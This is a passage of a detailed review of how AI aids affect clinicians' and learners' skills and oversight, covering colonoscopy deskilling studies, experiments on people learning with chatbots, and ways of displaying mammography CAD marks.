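| 97 facilities without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher where AI was available. Endoscopists with low and high initial adenoma detection rates improved by about the same amount, which surprised Dominitz, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Detection of cancers and sessile serrated lesions did not differ significantly.

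Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in those trials often worked both with and without it. If using AI made them worse on the unaided cases, the AI would look better by comparison. In this study, the Veterans Affairs control facilities had no AI installed, so it could not have caused such a decline there. AI still came out about five points ahead, so the benefit is not merely an artefact. The pooled trials found a larger benefit of eight points, which may reflect some exaggeration, but the patients and the starting rates also differed.

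In the same study, regression to the mean may explain some of the improvement among endoscopists who started with a low ADR. Among those who started below 40%, 55% of the endoscopists with AI later reached 40%, but so did 20% of those at control facilities without AI.

A gain with AI available is compatible with a loss of unaided skill, because the overall ADR is an average of colonoscopies with AI and colonoscopies without it. If u is the share done with AI, then:

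overall ADR = u × ADR with AI + (1 − u) × ADR without AI

Suppose the endoscopists used AI in 80% of colonoscopies. If their unaided ADR stayed at 50.7%, their ADR with AI must have been about 56.0% to give the overall figure of 54.9%. If their unaided ADR fell by six points, as in Poland, their ADR with AI must have been about 57.5%. Both are plausible, and the researchers could not tell which had happened because they had no record of which colonoscopies used AI.

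In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters reported using AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Dominitz and colleagues write that AI's effect on deskilling "remains undetermined". In the interview with GI & Hepatology News, Dominitz compares the devices to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers worse at checking for themselves but may prevent more accidents than this causes.

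For patients, the comparison is fair as long as the extra adenomas are worth finding. That is still uncertain, because no randomised trial has shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether endoscopists could notice that their AI had stopped working properly.

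### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This would control for differences in season and waiting lists. But if AI changes endoscopists' habits for more than a short time, the effect would carry over into a following period without AI and make the results of the two periods look more alike.

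A better design would randomly assign whole clinics to have AI or not, as the Veterans Affairs study did, and switch the AI off on randomly chosen days at the clinics that have it. Researchers could then compare detection rates in unaided colonoscopies between the two groups, before installation and for at least a year afterwards. They would need to record withdrawal times, the reason for each examination and whether the AI was on. At the end, permanently switching the AI off at some clinics would show whether any decline was temporary.

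Such a trial would have to be large. With a starting ADR of 28%, a standard calculation shows that each kind of clinic would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall, and about 6,900 for a three-point fall. Allowing for differences between clinics would increase both numbers. The Veterans Health Administration does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so it could easily have run a trial this size. It has since decided to buy AI for all of its facilities, which will leave it without a comparison group.

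Even that trial would measure unaided skill, not oversight. None of these studies measured the endoscopists' catch rate. Researchers could estimate it by saving the AI's marks along with the video and counting the adenomas that endoscopists removed but the AI had not marked. They would also need to repeat the colonoscopy on some of the patients to find adenomas that both the endoscopist and the AI missed.

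## Trainees and beginners who learn with AI

The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas decades before they had AI. A beginner who has AI from the first day may never learn to find them alone, an effect called never-skilling. Radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* feared that residents, the doctors training in their specialty, would not develop diagnostic intuition if they always had AI. They mostly described this as a worry about the future rather than something they had seen. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same concern about ultrasound trainees, who might lack the skill they need to notice that the AI is wrong.

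### Radiology residents scoring chest X-rays

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight Italian medical residents, four in their first year and four in their third, to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. They rated each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with an AI system they could consult by clicking a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. Five experienced radiologists had agreed on the correct scores.

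The residents consulted the optional AI in 70% of cases. They made smaller errors with AI than without it. They also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.67 without AI, 0.79 with the optional version and 0.81 when it was always on, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but the experiment had no final test without AI, so it shows only that the residents did better while they had help. The AI was more accurate than the average radiologist, so residents who copied it would have given more accurate and more similar answers without learning anything.

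The study's measure of "resilience" to deskilling is really a measure of automation bias. Savardi and colleagues looked at X-rays where the AI's total was wrong by more than 2 points, the largest error experts considered acceptable. As the AI's error grew from 2 points to 3, the residents' errors grew about as fast. Beyond 3 points, the third-year residents' errors levelled off and the first-year residents' errors shrank.

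The residents therefore seem to have followed the AI's moderate mistakes and rejected its gross ones. Even with the gross mistakes, their scores were off by about 2.8 points on average, which is outside the acceptable range. They never scored the same X-rays without the AI, so some of that error may have nothing to do with it.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right. Tsim and colleagues treat this as mis-skilling, but it would be mis-skilling only if the students kept making the same mistakes once the AI was gone.

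AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with computer-aided diagnosis software, or with an expert. On a test after the training, the groups averaged 38, 52 and 54 points respectively. These scores are evidence of learning only if the residents took the test without the software, and the groups were tiny in any case.

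### Endoscopists who trained with AI

AI helps trainee endoscopists while they use it. In a randomised trial described in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, it raised trainees' adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 13 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 32% to 45%. The least experienced trainees gained most. These results don't show how well the trainees could perform without AI.

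Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the unaided work of three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it at a single Polish centre. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers reviewed the records of each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after qualifying.

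| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 3 | 3 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesion detection rate | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Advanced adenoma detection rate | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on every measure, although the difference for advanced adenomas was not significant. They did better even on sessile lesions, where the researchers on the other Polish study thought deskilling might be worst.

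Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly by using AI. Its frequent false alarms may have helped, because the trainees had to look closely at each one. This is plausible for a tool that only draws boxes on a video. Trainees still have to steer the colonoscope, expose the lining and decide whether the marked spot is a polyp, so they still get most of the practice.

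But six endoscopists are too few to establish this. The published confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent evidence about the training, though only these six people were trained. The six also learned from various mentors, and the researchers had no record of their ADRs during training.

An earlier study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found ADRs between 14% and 36% among trainees. If endoscopists' ADRs have a standard deviation of six points, the average ADRs of two randomly chosen groups of three will differ by at least five points about 30% of the time. Their study is therefore better evidence against a large harm from training with AI than for a benefit, but it isn't strong evidence for either conclusion.

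The Norwegian study of AI's introduction and removal included seven endoscopists who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before it began. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% after losing it. The last average was pushed up because the three who had started with the lowest detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that period. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, the odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so there was no sign of lasting benefit or harm. That figure is not adjusted for differences between the patients, who were older in the last period and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, in which endoscopists find fewer such polyps. Both differences tend to raise the detection rate, so they may hide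 a small loss.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how much these doctors would have improved without AI. Their colonoscopies in the first and last periods were 17 months apart on average. If beginners normally get better over that time, AI may have held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' ADR stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies. If these doctors' ADR had also levelled off, they had little improvement to lose.

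A planned trial should give a clearer answer. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), it will compare trainees who learn colonoscopy with and without AI, then swap the two groups. The researchers will compare the adenomas each trainee finds with those the supervising expert finds, so that differences between patients don't distort the results.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

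In experiments outside medicine, researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and then tested everyone without it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all had at least four years' experience.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the entire solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

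Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a session of under an hour. The AI did not save a significant amount of time. However, every programmer who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

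The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which come closest to what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more practice. They encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix the errors themselves. Fixing some of them required understanding how Trio works. The explanation is plausible, but the breakdown by type of question was exploratory and based on only a few questions.

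The programmers had little reason to learn the Trio library thoroughly. They received a flat fee, Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as possible, and they didn't need Trio for their jobs. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for a year might use AI differently. The quiz also came too soon to measure how much either group would remember a week later.

### Giving up on fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments with American adults recruited online. Participants first worked through a series of problems, with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Each experiment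 took about 15 minutes.

The table sets these results beside Shen and Tamkin's. The effect size is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Delay before test | Score after AI | Score without AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | None | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 1 | 305 | None | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
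| Liu and colleagues, fractions 2 | 585 | None | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | None | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The first fractions experiment almost certainly exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

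Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. Each person had three problems, so a six-point gap means one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The reading experiment also began with a test, though of only one question, and found a gap of 13 points.

Liu and colleagues measured persistence by how often participants skipped problems. In the first fractions experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the problems, while those who had worked alone skipped 11%. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, and the difference was not significant. In the reading experiment, they were 8% and 1%. In all three experiments, extra skips account for about half of the drop in correct answers, and extra wrong answers account for the rest.

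Skipping reflects ability as well as motivation, because people are more likely to skip a problem they can't solve. But lost effort probably explains much of the result. Most adults learned fractions at school, and a few minutes with a chatbot can hardly have erased that. Participants earned the same regardless of how well they did, and some may have been annoyed to lose the assistant. So this is weaker evidence of never-skilling than the programming experiment, where the subject was new to everyone.

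Cheating is another concern in online studies. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved the study to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, and it is unclear in which direction any cheating would have biased their results.

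### Asking for answers or for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers with AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How the programmer used AI | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
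| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 programmers in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% of those who had no AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. But the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. These averages are therefore not enough to conclude that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations.

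Random assignment limits that objection, because without AI these 24 programmers should have averaged about 67%, like the control group. If those who sought explanations would have scored 69% anyway, the others would have scored about 65%, and AI lowered their scores by 32 points. If the explanation seekers would have scored 80%, AI lowered their scores by 11 points and the others' by 21. So AI reduced what the group learned on average, but the experiment can't show that asking for explanations protects against that loss.

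Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment has the same weakness, with larger groups.

| How participants said they used AI | People | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who had no AI, and people who asked it for answers did worse. The groups had not differed significantly on the initial test, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they started with similar skill and motivation.

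The third row casts doubt on that. People who ignored the AI had practised in much the same way as the control group, who never had it, yet their score on the final problems was 12 points higher. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, so it probably reflects existing differences between people who turn down the AI's answers and everyone else. The answer seekers scored 12 points below the control group, and some of that gap may also reflect who chose to accept answers. The three easy fraction problems at the start were too crude a test to detect such differences.

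A fair comparison would randomly assign the kind of help. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani's team in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Ordinary access made their later unaided work worse, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. This matches the pattern in the two tables and suggests that self-selection doesn't fully explain it.

### Surveys and school marks

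Evidence from longer periods is mostly much weaker. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also became less confident that they could prove their answers to the harder problems were correct. Hümmer and colleagues interpret this as growing difficulty in verifying AI's work.

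The survey can't support that conclusion. Its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined, so a change between rounds may only reflect who answered. It had no comparison group without AI and no statistical tests. Lower confidence might even be a good sign, if people had learned how hard AI's answers are to check.

Hümmer and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 95% on a simple percentage problem to 48% on an optimisation problem, but people without AI also do worse on harder problems. The 95% is consistent with 20 correct answers out of 21 and the 48% with 11 out of 23, so the two figures may not describe the same people.

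Self-rated confidence is a poor substitute for a test. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. Self-reports can still be informative, since the programmers who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's study correctly said they had learned more. But self-reports can't show whether someone would notice a particular mistake.

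*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that students score far higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams where they can't. This gap does not measure AI's effect on their learning, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

### Will people lose the ability to supervise AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as planning a program, writing it and running it, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Some parts of the argument have much better support than others.

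AI agents are hard to oversee because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they may ask for permission so often that users approve requests without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That is believable, and it fits the finding that mammogram readers miss more cancers when the computer misses them. But this evidence shows how people behave while they use an agent, and they may be as skilled as ever without it.

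Mitchell and colleagues next claim that long use of AI erodes skills people already have. They write as if research had settled this, but the colonoscopy studies, which tested it most directly, have conflicting results. They also mention early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity during essay writing is a poor measure of whether someone can find a mistake in an agent's work.

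They also warn that beginners may never acquire the skills. The programming experiment supports this, because AI reduced how much people learned, especially about debugging. But the experiment covered less than an hour with a chatbot, and the warning is about years of work with agents. Over that time, someone who uses the same library every week could catch up or fall further behind.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chatbot did, because agents leave people with even less to do, but their own results suggest it isn't so simple. The programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes on average, longer than any other group, and learned least. Those who had it write everything took under 20 minutes and scored somewhat higher. With four people in each group, the difference in scores may be chance, but spending more time on a task evidently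 doesn't guarantee learning.

Even if beginners learn less with AI, it has not yet been shown that they will catch fewer of an agent's mistakes. They probably will, because in the mammography experiment with planted wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists resisted those suggestions much less often than very experienced ones. People who never gain that experience would presumably stay easy to mislead. But neither Shen and Tamkin nor Liu and colleagues gave people an AI's faulty work to check after the learning phase, so they did not measure how often people caught its mistakes.

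Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, so if weaker overseers approve bad work, the next system could learn to produce more of it. This could happen without a loss of skill, since a tired expert can also approve bad work. To show that lost skill drives the loop, researchers would have to find that people who have worked with an agent for months approve more faulty work than similar people who haven't, and that training on those approvals makes the system worse.

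## Changing when and how the computer's advice is shown

Readers catch fewer of the cases the computer misses when they can see its output. Every computer will miss some cases, but a screening service can decide when readers see the advice and what form it takes. Researchers have tried hiding the computer's marks until the reader has searched, showing them only on request, warning people about errors, and replacing the marks with a written message. Most participants in these studies had no medical training.

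### Searching before seeing the marks

A reader who immediately sees the computer's red box on a mammogram may look there first, judge that spot and stop before searching the rest of the breast. If the marks are hidden at first, the reader has to form an opinion from the images alone, and can then use the marks to find anything they overlooked. As long as the reader never drops a suspicion because the computer failed to mark it, the advice can only add to the cancers found.

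The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for CAD. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared it with showing the marks from the start. Twenty volunteers from the University of Warwick, with an average age of 19 and no training in reading mammograms, each judged 1,000 images under each condition. Kunar had pasted a cancer into one image in ten. The aid marked the cancer in 60% of these images, marked the wrong place in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

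On average, the volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when the marks were there from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly. But the volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they searched first (11%, compared with 6%).

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often the aid fails. The averages imply that searching first reduced misses among the other cancers by about 15 percentage points if they give the three kinds of cancer equal weight, or about 28 points if they give every cancer equal weight. If m is the share of cancers that the aid fails to mark correctly, the cost and the benefit are equal when:

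5 × (1 − m) = 15 × m, so m = 25%

With 28 in place of 15, the break-even point is 15%. Kunar's aid failed on 40% of the cancers, so volunteers missed fewer cancers overall by searching first. With an aid that failed on only 5%, the same volunteers would miss three or four more cancers in every 100 by searching first, even though they would catch more of the aid's misses. Better oversight of the aid therefore does not always mean better screening, though these figures come from 20 people and are only a rough guide.

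Unexpectedly, searching first significantly reduced misses only when the aid had marked the wrong spot. It did not significantly reduce them when the aid had marked nothing, which is when a reader most needs independent judgement.

The volunteers reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Kunar suggests that some of them overlooked the cancer, saw a mark elsewhere and assumed the computer had found something. They would then have given the right answer by trusting a wrong mark. But if that were the whole explanation, searching first should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a mark, and it didn't. Some volunteers may have kept a correct first answer. Asking them to click on the cancer would have distinguished those who found it from those who trusted a wrong mark.

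People tend to keep their first answers. Kunar's volunteers spent 1.25 seconds on their first answer and only half a second on their second, so they were hardly searching again. The pathology experts in Aubreville's experiment also gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted it, whether or not the suggestion was right. Answering first therefore gives some protection against bad advice but makes good advice less useful.

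### Does expecting help make the first search less careful?

A reader who knows that the computer will check the image afterwards may search less carefully at first. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 52 non-experts, who looked for clusters of calcium specks in synthetic images. Each person searched 100 images with no aid and 100 where marks appeared after a first search.

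Eye tracking showed that the first search covered significantly less of the image when marks would follow. Participants found more of the clusters that the aid then marked. They did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked ones, so the less thorough search did no clear harm.

That is weak reassurance if few clusters were unmarked. In a later experiment with the same images and set-up, Du-Crow's team left only four of every 40 clusters unmarked. If the first experiment did the same, a moderate fall in the catch rate could easily have gone undetected.

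Kunar argues that the Warwick results count against the safety-net worry, because people who searched first found more cancers than those who saw the marks immediately. But Du-Crow and colleagues compared searching first with having no aid. Both could be right, because people may search better before the marks appear than with the marks in view, but still worse than they would with no aid.

Searching first also doesn't stop a reader from changing their mind later. In the HTA trial, the British readers were told to examine the films before looking at the prompts, but some still took a missing prompt as a reason not to recall a woman.

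The Radboud group in the Netherlands has studied when to show the results of modern AI. After the group's 2025 eye-tracking study, Gommers said that finding the best moment would be essential for using AI safely, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The two displays in the group's experiment with misleading AI results, described earlier, apparently differed in timing.

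If so, timing made little difference, because the nine radiologists were about equally accurate with either display, whether the AI's results were correct or misleading. The experiment is small, but it deserves more weight than the student experiments because it tested radiologists on real mammograms.

An older Dutch study of human advice also found no benefit from early warnings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports that radiologists detected cancers at about the same rate whether or not radiographers had told them about suspicious areas before they started reading the images.

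### Showing a mark only when the reader asks

Another approach leaves the search entirely to the reader, who clicks on a suspicious spot to see the software's mark and score for it, if it has one. The software can then help the reader judge a spot but not notice it. Help with judgement may be more useful, since the Dutch eye-tracking study found that radiologists had looked at the cancer in nearly nine out of ten misses.

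Rianne Hupse and colleagues, also at Radboud, tested this on nine screening radiologists and three residents. Each read 200 real cases, 80 of them cancers, once with ordinary prompts and once with marks on request. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the readers found 91% of the cancers (73 of 80) with marks on request and 84% (67 of 80) with ordinary prompts.

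Those counts are odd, because 12 readers judging 80 cancers would have made 960 decisions in each condition. The counts may include only cancers for which the software had a mark to show. Ordinary prompts appeared only above a threshold, so they would have covered fewer cancers than the hidden marks.

Better evidence comes from a score between 0 and 1 for how well the readers located cancers while making few false alarms. It averaged 0.57 without help and 0.62 when readers could request marks for particular spots, a significant improvement. It did not change with ordinary prompts, which the readers switched on all at once after searching and recording their findings.

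Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah found a similar advantage among students who looked for a letter T among Ls. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports that 30 students did much worse on targets the aid missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained a target. In a second experiment, 31 other students saw the aid's advice only after selecting a spot, and its misses no longer affected their performance. These students also did slightly better with the aid than without it when targets were rare.

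The result did not carry over to a more realistic task. In *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), just over 40 non-experts searched synthetic images for calcium clusters. They found 67.3% of the clusters without help and 65.7% when they could request the computer's marks. They made about as many false alarms either way, and averaged 12.1 seconds per image without the aid and 13.4 seconds with it.

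The clicks help explain why. The aid had marks for 36 of the 40 clusters, but the median participant asked about only 15 of those. People can't ask about a cluster they haven't noticed. Participants usually reported a cluster when they uncovered a correct mark, but they also reported one for about 70% of the false marks they uncovered.

The median participant also clicked on more than 100 spots where the aid had no mark, and reported a cluster at only about 1% of them. Most of these spots were harmless, but Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people took the lack of a mark as reassurance, as the British readers did. This could be dangerous when a reader correctly suspects a cancer that the computer has missed, because clicking on it brings up no mark.

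People may also choose not to ask for the advice. In another experiment with 20 volunteers, Kunar let them decide after each first answer whether to see the aid's marks for the whole image, and they did so only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always visible, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Much of this difference arose because they used the aid less. The Italian residents who scored chest X-rays consulted their optional AI twice as often, so how often people ask probably depends on the task and on how much they trust the aid.

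### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

A warning is easy to add to any product. Kunar and Watson (2023, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*) ran three experiments on warnings, each with 40 untrained volunteers. Half the volunteers read about the benefits of the computer's marks, and half read about their dangers. The computer marked 60% of the cancers correctly.

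The first, mild warning said that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It made no measurable difference. Besides affecting what volunteers noticed, a mark in the wrong place made those who had found the real cancer more likely to call it benign.

In the second experiment, one group read a warning that the marks were often wrong, which ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The other group read that the marks were accurate and that they should use them. Half of the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer of the wrongly marked cancers and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers.

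The evidence for these benefits is thin. In Kunar and Watson's own Bayesian analysis, each result was only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none. The warning also didn't help with cancers that had no mark at all. Warned volunteers spent slightly less time on each image than the others (1.6 seconds instead of 1.7), although Kunar and Watson had expected them to search more thoroughly.

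In the third experiment, only one image in ten contained a cancer. The same strong warning still reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced misses. This is a concern for screening, where cancers are about ten times rarer than in this experiment.

The experiments also lacked a group that received no message, so the difference between the two groups could mean that the warning reduced reliance on the marks or that the encouragement increased it. If encouragement was the cause, a hospital could avoid the added reliance by not overselling the product.

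The strong warning would be hard to use in a clinic. It was reasonably accurate for an aid that was wrong so often, but it would be false for an AI system that finds nearly every cancer. A service that pays for such a system also can't sensibly tell its readers to ignore it. The service could tell them which kinds of cancer the system tends to miss, but Kunar and Watson did not test that.

### A written message instead of marks

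Marks may be hard to ignore because they stand out and cover part of the image. Patterson and Kunar therefore replaced them with a message beside the mammogram indicating whether the computer had detected a possible cancer. But a message doesn't show the reader where to look.

Their 152 participants, untrained volunteers who received course credit, each judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The computer flagged 20 of those and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Each participant saw one of four versions:

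| Message on suspected cancers | Message on all other images | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | 39 |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 |

People still followed the advice when it was moved off the image. Overall, they missed more cancers when the computer had not flagged them, and they raised more false alarms when it had wrongly flagged cancer. They missed the fewest cancers with the first version, and false alarms were about the same in all four.

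People missed more cancers when every image came with a message than when only suspicious images did. A "Cancer Absent" message seems to be more persuasive than no message. This matters for modern AI, which often gives every examination a risk score. A service could instead show only the scores above a threshold, although readers would soon learn what a missing score meant.

Vaguer wording did not clearly help. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was smaller with "likely" than with "present", but people were also worse at telling cancers from healthy images. In the second version, they missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

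The experiment can't show that messages are better than marks, because nobody saw marks on the image. Nobody worked without the computer's advice either, so differences between the images could explain some of the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers.

### Where to set the threshold

All of these displays depend on a threshold, the minimum score at which the software shows a finding. With a lower threshold, the software marks more cancers but also marks more healthy women's mammograms.

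*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how much CAD can increase false alarms. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases with and without an older CAD tool. Thirty-one of the cases were earlier mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer, so most of these cancers were hard to see. The tool made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked 82% of the healthy women. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%.

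If 9 women in 1,000 had cancer, changes of that size would mean at most one more cancer found and about 70 more healthy women recalled. A second human reader adds six or seven false recalls for each extra cancer found. Radiologists recall far fewer women in a clinic than in a test, so the real number of extra recalls would probably be lower than 70, but the difference from a second reader is large.

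The same trade-off applies to modern AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that AI software had a significantly higher recall rate than radiologists when every examination it rated as intermediate or elevated risk counted as positive.

A hypothetical example shows what a lower threshold has to achieve. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 90 have cancer. A lower threshold reduces the number of unmarked cancers from nine to four, but places marks on 2,000 more healthy women's mammograms. In the 2004 British experiment, readers with CAD recalled 81% of the marked cancers and 39% of those the computer had missed. If marking a cancer made all of that difference, the five new marks would lead to about two more cancers being found:

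5 × (0.81 − 0.39) ≈ 2

Finding two more cancers would justify about 13 false recalls, by the standard applied to a second human reader. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if the new marks lead readers to recall fewer than about one in 150 of the 2,000 healthy women. The estimate of two cancers is also optimistic, because the newly marked cancers would have the lowest scores, and a low score may reassure the reader.

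Reading time is probably a smaller problem. In Taib and colleagues' 2026 experiment, readers took nine seconds longer over mammograms with four or more marks than over those with none. Even if the mammograms of all 2,000 women took nine seconds longer to read, each reader would spend only five more hours on them. An earlier study also found that more marks meant longer reading, but Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) doubted that this was true in everyday practice and set out to check in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*.

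A lower threshold also makes a missing mark more reassuring, so readers may miss a larger share of the few cancers that remain unmarked.

Showing marks only on request eases the trade-off, because readers never see most of the false ones. In Du-Crow and colleagues' 2020 experiment, the median participant uncovered ten of 200 false marks. The software can therefore use a lower threshold without covering the image in marks, but it still can't alert readers to a cancer they haven't noticed.

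### Who took part, and for how long

| Study | Participants | Images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar | 40 untrained volunteers | Mammograms with added cancers | Marks from the start |
| Du-Crow and colleagues, 2019 | 52 non-experts | Synthetic | No aid |
| Radboud timing experiment | 9 radiologists | Real mammograms | No aid |
| Hupse's team | 9 radiologists and 3 residents | Real mammograms | No aid and ordinary prompts |
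| Drew's team | 61 students | Letters | No aid |
| Du-Crow and colleagues, 2020, marks on request | Just over 40 non-experts | Synthetic | No aid |
| Kunar and Watson | 120 untrained volunteers | Mammograms with added masses | The opposite message |
| Patterson and Kunar | 152 untrained volunteers | Mammograms with added cancers | Other messages |

None of these studies tested warnings or written messages on radiologists. Experiments with untrained volunteers can show how attention responds to a red box, but the volunteers know only the few examples of cancer they have just seen. In the experiments by Kunar and by Kunar and Watson, they also looked at each image for only a second or two, while the radiologists in the 2025 Dutch study took about half a minute over each examination. Kunar and Watson acknowledge that people without medical expertise may rely on the marks more than clinicians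 do.

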